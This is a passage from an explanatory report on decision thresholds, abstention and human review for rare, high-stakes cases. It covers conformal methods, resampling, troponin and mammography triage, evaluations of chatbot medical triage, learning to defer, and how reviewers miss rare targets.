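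Conformal risk control extends the idea from wrong labels to other losses, including the miss rate. It requires a loss that never increases as the threshold becomes more cautious. The miss rate over all rare cases meets that condition, but the error rate among decided cases may not, since abstaining can remove right answers faster than wrong ones. Yu and Liu (*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, 2026) point out that the standard method limits the average loss over all cases, not over the decided ones.

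Learn then Test can handle losses that go up and down as the thresholds change. It assumes that each candidate threshold pair breaks a cap, and accepts the pair only if the data are strong evidence against that. One version makes every test stricter as the number of candidates grows. Another tests the pairs in an order fixed beforehand and stops at the first failure. On the bell curves with averages 2 apart, the first version abstained on 69.2% of cases and the second on 42.6%, which is about the same as Rava and Gang's procedure. On a harder problem with 100 calibration examples per class, the two versions abstained on 99.9% and 77.6%, compared with 20.1% for Rava and Gang's procedure. The choice of method can therefore matter as much as the amount of data.

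Yu and Liu add a minimum for how often the system must answer, and their method returns "infeasible" if the data cannot support both this minimum and the error cap. A designer would find that result more useful than a system that meets its error limits by abstaining on everything. But their error cap applies to all the decided cases pooled together, so a rare class would need a separate check.

### Resampling

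Designers with too few rare examples often rebalance the training data by discarding ordinary cases, duplicating rare ones or creating synthetic rare ones. The best-known way to create synthetic examples is SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), which picks a rare example and one of its five nearest rare neighbours, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them.

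Like reweighting, rebalancing makes the model overestimate how common the class is. If it has changed only the share of each class, the correction is exact:

true odds = model's odds × (true base-rate odds ÷ base-rate odds in training)

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested this correction on SMOTE with five data sets. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Liu suggests, but does not prove, that SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like, which a formula for base rates cannot undo. Fitting a new conversion from scores to probabilities on held-out real data reduced the error to 0.026, but required real examples that the designer might have wanted for training.

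Discarding ordinary cases harmed calibration the most. In a data set with 34 rare examples and 70 ordinary cases for each of them, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu found that most of the increase came from training on only about 50 cases. The original error of 0.008 is weak evidence of a good model, because a model that gave every case the same 1.4% probability would also have an error near zero and be useless for finding the rare class.

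Rebalancing may not be worth the trouble, especially for a designer who already sets thresholds carefully. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that new variants beat SMOTE in 79% of decided comparisons in papers by the variants' inventors. But independent studies found that the gains from such methods shrink once the model is strong and the threshold is tuned.

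Rebalancing the training set does not harm the guarantees, which hold for any score as long as the calibration cases are real and separate, but rebalancing the calibration set can invalidate them. Thirty rare examples support a limit of about 10%. Copying them ten times produces 300 examples that seem to support a 1% limit, but the copies add no information. Blending examples before splitting the data has a similar effect, because a training example may then be a mixture of two calibration cases. Intharah and colleagues estimate that this mistake occurs in 37% of applications.

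### Synthetic examples and expert estimates

Generative models can produce rare examples, and developers use them to train filters for dangerous requests. Using them for calibration is riskier. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes a system that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from images. Calibration on synthetic images gave a guarantee that failed on real photographs of a laboratory model. Altering the synthetic images to look more like the photographs brought the success rate back up to the target for error limits of 10% or more. This result is not guaranteed to hold, because nobody can measure the remaining difference without labelled real images.

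Bashari and colleagues found a safer way to combine real and synthetic examples than simply mixing them. Their method uses the synthetic examples to set the threshold, but limits how far it can move using the scores of the real examples at two chosen ranks. If the synthetic examples are realistic, the share of rare cases caught comes close to the target. If they are bad, that share still stays at or above a floor, on average over calibration sets. Simple mixing has no such floor. A designer might aim to catch 95% of rare cases with a floor of 80%, in which case bad synthetic examples could raise the average miss rate from 5% to at most 20%. Bashari and colleagues report improvements with as few as 15 real examples.

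*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends this approach to other losses, such as the miss rate. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) uses earlier tasks to learn how many synthetic examples to add and how much weight to give them. Its guarantee assumes that the new task comes from the same population as the earlier ones. A hospital with records of many common diseases could try this, but there may be no earlier tasks comparable to detecting a rare and catastrophic event.

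An expert's judgement can also substitute for data. Suppose an engineer believes that the miss rate is about 0.1%, and is as confident as if they had seen one miss in 1,000 cases. If Bayes' rule is used to combine that belief with 60 real cases and no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 0.3%, compared with about 5% from the 60 cases alone. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the engineer's belief, and 60 cases are too few to show whether that belief is wrong, since even a classifier that misses 2% of rare cases will often catch all 60. The combined result may be the best available estimate, but it no longer guarantees how often the system fails, so a regulator should see both limits.

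### If future rare cases are different

All these methods assume that future rare cases resemble past ones. Rava and Gang allow the base rate to change, but not the mix of cases within a class. If 5% of future missiles are of a new type that the classifier always misses, a certified miss rate of 1% becomes about 6%, and more calibration data on the old types will not lower it. People who want to get past a filter have an incentive to look for new types of case that it misses.

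Even the past examples may be less varied than their number suggests. The calculations treat them as independent, but 299 missiles of one type, fired in one week and recorded by one radar, provide little evidence about other missiles. For some purposes they are closer to one example than to 299. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent cases. Their mass-killing data cover about 50 years and probably include many countries more than once, so the 60 onsets may contain less information than 60 independent events would.

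## Ordering another test: three-way decisions in medical triage

A doctor who is unsure whether a patient is ill can often order another test, an option that a missile crew lacks. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, worked out when testing is worthwhile. Their rule sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor orders the test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

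### When a test is worth its risk

Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, B the benefit of treating someone who is ill, H the harm of treating someone who is not, and r the harm that the test itself does. B and H correspond to the costs of a miss and a false alarm. The test has a sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Compared with sending the patient home, the expected gains are:

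- treat: pB − (1 − p)H
- test: p × sensitivity × B − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × H − r

Testing beats sending the patient home if its expected gain is above zero, and treating at once beats testing if treatment has the larger gain. Solving for p gives the two thresholds:

test if p > ((1 − specificity) × H + r) / ((1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B)

treat without testing if p > (specificity × H − r) / (specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B)

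In an invented example, treating a disease saves 100 of every 1,000 patients who have it and kills 10 of every 1,000 who don't. Without a test, the doctor should treat anyone whose probability of disease is above 9.1%. The table shows what changes with a test that has 95% specificity.

| Sensitivity | Deaths per 1,000 tests | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0.6% | 49% |
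| 90% | 1 | 1.7% | 44% |
| 90% | 5 | 6.1% | 23% |
| 90% | 8 | never | 9.1% |
| 70% | 1 | 2.1% | 22% |

Even a harmless test is pointless when the probability of illness is above 49%, because the doctor should treat the patient whatever the result. If a patient has a 60% chance of being ill, for example, a negative result lowers it only to 14%, which is still high enough to treat. The National Academies describe an exercise test that could only move the probability of disease to 98% or 76%, a difference many physicians would consider too small to justify the test.

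A less sensitive test mainly lowers the upper threshold, because a patient who is probably ill has the most to lose from a false negative. Reducing the sensitivity from 90% to 70% halves that threshold but barely moves the lower one.

The formulas assume that the test is equally accurate in every patient. Troponin breaks that assumption, because its level takes time to rise.

### Two blood tests an hour apart

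Hospitals use a three-way rule like this every day for suspected heart attacks. Doctors measure troponin when the patient arrives and again an hour later. The European Society of Cardiology's 0/1-hour algorithm then places the patient in a rule-out, observe or rule-in zone. *Effectiveness of rapid rule-out strategy for acute coronary syndrome* reports that European and American guidelines both recommend the algorithm for heart attacks that lack the clearest ECG signs. The troponin cut-offs below are in nanograms per litre of blood.

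| Decision | Established Roche troponin T test | Newer "Gen 6" test |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out on arrival | below 5 | below 8 |
| Rule out after an hour | below 12 on arrival, change below 3 | below 18 on arrival, change below 2 |
| Rule in on arrival | 52 or more | 112 or more |
| Rule in after an hour | change of 5 or more | change of 10 or more |
| Observe | everyone else | everyone else |

The established protocol allows an immediate rule-out only if the pain began more than three hours earlier. If the pain is more recent, the test is not yet reliable, so the protocol in effect abstains, however low the reading is.

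The Gen 6 cut-offs come from *Diagnostic validation of a novel high-sensitivity cardiac troponin T assay*. The immediate rule-in limit is more than twice the old one, so a hospital that switched to the new test but kept the old limits would probably rule in many patients who belong in the observe zone. Of the study's 1,415 patients, 171 had an infarction, and its counts imply the following split.

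| Zone | Patients | Patients with an infarction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out | 769 (54%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Observe | 412 (29%) | 30 (7%) |
| Rule in | 234 (17%) | 137 (59%) |

All four missed infarctions were type 2, meaning the heart ran short of oxygen for a reason other than a newly blocked artery, such as a very fast pulse.

The size of the observe zone varies a lot. It included 26% of 2,286 patients with breathlessness in *Association of accompanying dyspnoea with diagnosis and outcome of patients*, and 40% of 407 patients in *Comprehensive validation of early diagnostic algorithms for myocardial infarction*. Among the breathless patients in the zone, 18% had an infarction. These patients, about 105 people, accounted for nearly a quarter of all infarctions in the breathless group, so a hospital that treated "observe" as a mild form of "rule out" would miss many infarctions.

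The society chose cut-offs to give a sensitivity of at least 99% and a correct diagnosis in at least 70% of the patients ruled in. The established test met both targets in the breathless patients, with 99.3% and 79.4%, but results were worse in other groups. *High-sensitivity troponin I with or without ultra-sensitive copeptin for the instant rule-out* reports four misses among 402 patients ruled out, with a sensitivity of 98.2% overall and 96.9% in patients whose symptoms had begun less than six hours earlier. In *Sex and race differences*, 13 of 821 patients in the rule-out zone (1.6%) had an infarction or died of heart disease within 30 days. Nine of the 13 events belonged to the original visit, so most were infarctions already present when the protocol ruled the patient out.

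Part of the variation comes from the base rate. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin and the early rule out of myocardial infarction* discusses a systematic review of hospitals where the share of patients with an infarction ranged from 2% to 32%. Suppose the protocol catches 99% of infarctions and rules out 60% of everyone else. About one in 2,900 ruled-out patients would have an infarction at a base rate of 2%, compared with about one in 130 at 32%.

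Patients in the observe zone usually have another troponin test at three hours and an ultrasound of the heart. In the same review, 0.7% of them died or had another serious cardiac event within 30 days, but 8.1% did within a year, compared with 10% of the ruled-in patients and 0.8% of the ruled-out ones. Further testing can settle whether a patient is having a heart attack today, but many of these people evidently have some other serious illness. If the hospital sends them home as soon as it rules out a heart attack, it has resolved the abstention but left much of the risk unaddressed.

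### How many doctors should read a scan

In the troponin protocol, a committee fixes the limits and every hospital with the same test uses them. A machine-learning system can instead learn the limits from cases that both the model and a doctor have assessed. An early example was CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023. For each past case, it needed the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, but not the image. It used these to estimate the scores at which clinicians had been right more often than the model, and it deferred to the clinician at those scores. The abstention band therefore did not have to be centred on the scores where the model was least certain, since doctors might do no better than the model on those cases.

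On British mammograms, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same miss rate and 66% less work for clinicians. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it cut false alarms by 5% to 15% at the same miss rate for three of the five commercial models it was paired with. These were all old cases, and the clinicians had formed their opinions without CoDoC, so the results could not show how doctors would behave once they knew a machine had picked their cases.

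The MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients in southwest Sweden. The trial, reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with an AI system called Transpara. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further examination unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

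The AI system never cleared anyone by itself. It determined only how many radiologists read each examination, and the default was one. When the software failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the examination, which was the standard procedure.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
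| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The last three rows come from the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years, so they are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change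 ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the gain in sensitivity came from cancers that would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding those early may save lives, particularly since most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But some might never have caused harm, and the trial's follow-up is too short to tell which.

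MASAI also does not show how much of the benefit came from the choice between one reader and two. The system marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher, and the radiologists could see the risk scores. A single reader with those marks may be better than a single reader without them. Separating the two effects would have required a third group, with scores used only to assign readers. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, could also have made radiologists less careful with low-scoring images.

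### A chatbot that was not allowed to ask

Asking for more information is especially valuable for a consumer chatbot because it has only what the user types, whereas a nurse or doctor in hospital triage can examine the patient. In the best-known test of such a tool, the chatbot could not ask for more information.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 scenarios, each written with and without findings such as lab results. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to assign each case a level of urgency. The researchers then varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had offered an opinion about the symptoms. Half the cases had one correct answer, and among those the tool did worst on the least and most urgent.

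| Correct advice | Written cases | Responses | Correct | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | 65% too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | |
| Go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% not urgent enough |

The 52% figure is weak evidence about emergencies in general. The emergency row covers only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check, the tool recognised stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta in all 128 responses. "When there was a textbook medical emergency, ChatGPT got it right," Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

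Other results suggest that the tool did not put much weight on avoiding misses. When both the emergency department and a visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, it chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. A system designed to treat a miss as much worse than a false alarm should usually choose the more urgent one. Reassurance or alarm from friends and family also changed its recommendations in borderline cases, more often towards less urgent care than towards more.

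The tool also had a banner linking to a suicide and crisis line, as a separate way to hand people over. The banner appeared in only 4 of 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 variations without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal results, although the danger was the same. This seems a worse failure than the asthma errors, because normal lab results are no evidence that someone is safe, and the person who most needs the banner may never see it.

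Michigan Public reports that OpenAI said the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, and Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company as saying the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The disclaimer does not help much, since people with chest pain will ask anyway. The complaint about realism is stronger, because the prompt told the tool to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask a clarifying question.

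In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models on the same 60 cases in several formats. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table shows how often the models rated the four emergencies as less urgent than the original physicians had.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated too low |
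|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |

Free text looks dangerous here, contrary to what critics of the original study might expect. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation rescues triage, but later withdrew this as a general claim. However, the free-text errors were all scored as recommendations to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, when the models had typically advised being seen the same day. For ketoacidosis, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or if no check was possible. This is Pauker and Kassirer's middle option, testing before deciding, with a sensible default for a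 patient who cannot do the test. Two AI judges had to convert the plan into one letter and scored only its main recommendation, so it counted as a miss.

About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model did not know, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. Neither study let the patient reply. In a conversation, a model can order another test, but the patient has to carry it out, so the safety of such an answer depends on whether the patient, for example, measures their ketones or stops reading at "be seen today". *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study in which a chatbot triaged well on its own, but much less accurately when real people supplied the information. Some users left things out or misread the first answer.

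The reply weakens the case for the 52% figure but doesn't show that the models triage safely. In every format, most answers rated the asthma case without measurements below "emergency", including most of ChatGPT Health's. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest that the original standard may be too strict for a patient who can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler, and the clinician who audited their results agreed. Three other clinicians disagreed, but all three had helped to run the original study.

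Later models do better on some tests, though the samples remain small. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated 4 of 50 high-risk breathing cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Even if those 50 cases were a fair sample of real ones, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.

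### Who decides how many misses are acceptable

Doctors mostly decide by intuition. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where the doctor wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Both choices agree with the formulas, but few doctors calculate with them. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that clinicians do not use the threshold method, and that the thresholds they state differ from the ones they act on. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that there is no agreed way to find the right threshold, and that it varies with the patient's condition and with the weight that doctors and informed patients give to each harm.

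Committees instead set targets for whole classes of patients, such as the cardiologists' 99% sensitivity. For tuberculosis, *Using artificial intelligence to read chest radiographs for tuberculosis detection* judged three AI systems against a target from FIND, a non-profit organisation that works on diagnostic tests. Under that target, a triage test should detect at least 95% of people with the disease and clear at least 80% of those without it. Like Ralston's caps for aircraft, these targets do not account for the base rate. Among 1,000 people of whom 100 have tuberculosis, a test that just meets the FIND target misses 5 and raises 180 false alarms. If only 10 have the disease, it misses an average of 0.5 people and raises 198 false alarms.

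A sensitivity target also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with an unnecessary stay. In the Gen 6 troponin study, the rule applied on arrival cleared 315 people without an infarction and missed one with an infarction. The rule for the second blood test cleared another 450 and missed three more. A hospital that adopts the second rule accepts one extra miss for every 150 patients without an infarction it spares from observation, so it treats a miss as less than 150 times as bad as an unnecessary stay. Three misses are too few to estimate that ratio precisely, and some doctors would count a type 2 infarction as less serious.

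MASAI's 20% margin partly reflects how large a trial the researchers could run, as well as how many missed cancers seemed acceptable. With that margin, about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women would still have counted as no worse than standard screening. Showing that the results fell within it took about 100,000 participants. A 10% margin would have needed roughly four times as many, more than most screening programmes could recruit.

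Consumer chatbots have no comparable target. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that these chatbots may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. A regulator that required this would have to choose a miss rate, but would first have to decide which patients count as emergencies. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' audit, a clinician reviewed 15 contested answers, and the advice the clinician preferred fell within the original study's accepted range for only six.

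## What people do with the cases handed to them

The simplest formula for the two thresholds assumes that reviewers decide every case correctly. In practice they make mistakes, and their error rate depends partly on which cases the system sends them, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare.

### Deferring where the person does better

CoDoC was an example of learning to defer, in which a system hands over the cases where a person is likely to do better than the model, not just those where the model is unsure. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a loss for this that later methods have adapted. The system pays 1 for every wrong final decision, whoever makes it:

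L = P(classifier decides and h ≠ Y) + P(person decides and J ≠ Y)

The best rule is to defer to a person when their chance of being right on such a case is at least as high as the probability of the model's top class. The system should therefore keep a case on which the model is 60% sure if reviewers get only 55% of similar cases right. It should hand over a case on which the model is 95% sure if reviewers get 99% of similar cases right, perhaps because they can see a medical history that the model lacks.

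This loss is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag turn the problem into cost-sensitive classification, which Elkan had studied, by adding "defer" to the list of classes. In each training example, a wrong class costs 1 and the right class costs nothing. "Defer" costs 1 if the person got that example wrong and nothing if they got it right. The model gives every option a share q, with the shares adding up to 1, and training minimises

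−log q(true class) − s × log q(defer)

where s is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the two classes have probabilities of 80% and 20% for some kind of case, and the person gets 90% of such cases right. With enough data, the shares settle at 42%, 11% and 47% (0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, each divided by 1.9). "Defer" has the largest share, so the system hands the case over.

A simpler method trains the classifier first and then compares its confidence with the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail if the classifier is too simple to handle every case. Suppose the person is perfect on the larger of two groups of patients. A simple classifier trained on everyone may do badly on both groups, while one trained together with the deferral rule can specialise in the smaller group. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with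 Workload Constraints*, object that a classifier trained this way will do worst on the cases meant for people, which it will have to decide itself if staff are absent. For a dangerous rare class, that seems a good reason to train the classifier and the deferral rule separately.

Like Chow's rule, the loss above counts all errors equally, which does not suit a rare class. Suppose a case has a one in 1,000 chance of being rare, and the reviewer catches 90% of rare cases and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. Calling the case ordinary is right 99.9% of the time, and the reviewer is right 99.0% of the time, so the rule never defers such a case. With the earlier costs of 10,000 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 1 for a review, calling it ordinary has an average cost of 10, and deferring it has an average cost of 2.1. The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss allows such costs, but someone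 has to specify them.

### Who gets which case

If one analyst is better than everyone else at everything, a rule that assigns each case separately sends that analyst the whole queue. Alves and colleagues avoid this by assigning cases in batches. One model predicts how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, and a solver then finds the best assignment for the batch within each analyst's quota. The method can learn from records in which only one analyst saw each case, as in most organisations' records.

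A test of the new method used a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model picked out suspicious applications for a team of nine analysts, and the new method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. However, the analysts were simulated, so they could not tire or hurry. The test also gave the classifier only about a tenth of the alerts, roughly the same share as each analyst, although a real bank could let the classifier decide any number of them.

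A system may also learn to send nearly every case to one generally good expert and neglect a specialist. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a training method that gives each expert its own confidence margin. The paper deals with imbalance among experts, not classes, and its experts were fixed computer models. The method would help with a rare class only if the neglected specialist were the one who recognises it.

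### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a content filter handles 10 million cases a day and defers 0.5% of them. At 400 reviews per person per day, those 50,000 deferred cases require 125 reviewers. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, each case gets 72 seconds. If reviewers work five days a week and the filter runs for seven, the operator has to employ 175 people, before allowing for holidays.

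Suppose the operator halves the lower threshold from 0.0001 to 0.00005, and this doubles the deferrals. The operator then needs 250 reviewers a day. With only 125, either each case gets 36 seconds or half the cases get the default action without review. If the scores are calibrated, the 50,000 additional cases contain between 2.5 and 5 rare ones, so 125 more reviewers would find at most five more rare cases a day. That could still be worthwhile if missing one rare case is as bad as having to do 20,000 reviews.

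The additional cases also make rare cases a smaller share of the queue. Suppose the original 50,000 cases included 80 rare ones and reviewers caught 80% of them, or 64. Adding 50,000 cases with four more rare ones brings the total to 84. If the lower share of rare cases raised the reviewers' miss rate from 20% to 24%, they would still find only about 64, even though the operator had doubled the staff.

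*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* gives figures for this trade-off from 99,489 breast screening examinations in Norway. If radiologists had read only the 29,042 examinations that an AI system scored 8 or higher, they would have missed 21 of the 688 cancers found at screening. Reading those scored 6 and 7 as well would have recovered six of the 21, at about 2,550 additional examinations per cancer, and reduced the share of examinations read that had cancer from 2.3% to 1.5%. Without any filter, the share was 0.7%. These calculations assume that radiologists would find the same cancers if they read fewer examinations, but they might find more.

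### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in pictures that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did (Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

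Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that many of these misses were slips. People got so used to pressing "absent" that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. At 2% prevalence, 10 people who could correct their previous answer missed 10% of targets, while 10 people who couldn't missed 31%. Kunar cites several later studies in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones after experimenters had removed such slips. Slips therefore seem to explain part of the effect in fast tasks. They are a less likely explanation in radiology, where Fleck and Mitroff note that readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

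Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity causes many misses in radiology, and cited a large laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that had found no significant effect on accuracy. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) then tested for the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the examinations showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic were found by all six.

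The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity was not the only difference. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real. Their argument is reasonable, although a quiet room with no other duties might also have helped the radiologists in the laboratory.

The null result in radiology and the hospital result are easier to reconcile if rarity changes how much evidence people demand more than it changes how well they tell targets from other things. Gur and colleagues had measured the latter ability across all possible cut-offs. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this pattern. Rarity shifted people strongly towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, with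 no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things.

The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can be a sign of publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the necessary data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers seldom get such prompt feedback at work, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the problem.

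Demanding more evidence for a rarer target can be reasonable. Ralston's rule for aircraft does this, but it also accounts for error costs. With 80 rare cases in a queue of 50,000 and the costs used above, a reviewer should flag any case whose evidence has a likelihood ratio above about 0.6, including some that look slightly more ordinary than dangerous. Few people would do this after a morning of harmless cases, so an operator who wants it has to set the threshold explicitly and accept the false alarms.

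People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study in which participants made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to wandering attention. Reviewers who lower their standard of evidence will still miss targets they never look at.

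*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers. A particular kind of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A team that reviews dangerous requests could therefore be good at spotting the usual kinds and still miss an unusual one.

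### Whether filtering helps

A filter removes mostly ordinary cases, so rare ones make up a larger share of what reviewers see, which should make reviewers miss fewer of them. In the fraud data of Alves and colleagues, fraud made up about 1% of all applications but 11% of alerts after filtering. When they allowed three times as many false alarms, fraud fell to 6% of alerts.

For a very rare class, though, filtering may not raise the share enough to matter. If filtering leaves 80 rare cases in 50,000, their share is still only 0.16%. Evans and colleagues thought that raising the share of cancers from 0.3% to 1% was unlikely to change how radiologists behaved, and Caruso and colleagues found few studies below 1%. Nobody can say with much confidence how reviewers respond to a change from 0.001% to 0.16%.

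Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, came close to testing a filtered queue. They had three radiologists read 758 mammograms from ordinary Swedish screening, half from women with cancer, without knowing the proportion. Two of them read each examination and then discussed any that either had flagged. Six weeks later, the radiologists read the same mammograms again with an AI system's score and marks on the screen.

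| Reading | Cancers found, of 379 | False alarms, of 379 healthy women |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| Half with cancer, no AI | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |
| Half with cancer, AI shown | 284 (75%) | 53 (14%) |

Without AI, the radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers had and raised 118 more false alarms. That is worthwhile when half the women on the list have cancer, but reading the same way in ordinary screening would mean calling back a third of healthy women. The comparison is imperfect because different radiologists did the original readings, with access to earlier images and real consequences for patients. A queue in which 2% of cases belong to the rare class would presumably have a much smaller effect than one with 50%.

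### When the machine's answer misleads

When Al-Bazzaz and colleagues put the AI results on the screen, radiologists showed automation bias, meaning they trusted the machine too readily. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Overall, they found 23 fewer cancers and raised 71 fewer false alarms. They avoided about three false alarms for each additional cancer missed, which most people would consider a bad trade.

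In the individual readings, the readers withdrew 168 flags after seeing the AI results and added only six. Fifty-seven of the 168 were for women with cancer. The readers also spent 13 seconds on each examination instead of 21, although this may be partly because they had seen the images before.

The trouble arose partly because the researchers had set the AI system's cut-off for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. In a list where half the cases were cancer, a "negative" was much weaker evidence against cancer than it appeared. The same mismatch arises whenever a system defers a case and shows the reviewer an answer based on a cut-off chosen for the unfiltered population. Reviewers of deferred cases have even less reason to follow the model, because a case is deferred when the model's answer is considered too unreliable to decide it.

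In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues more broadly against relying on people to catch a machine's mistakes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, so the crew mostly watches. Hawley writes that people are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of such work.

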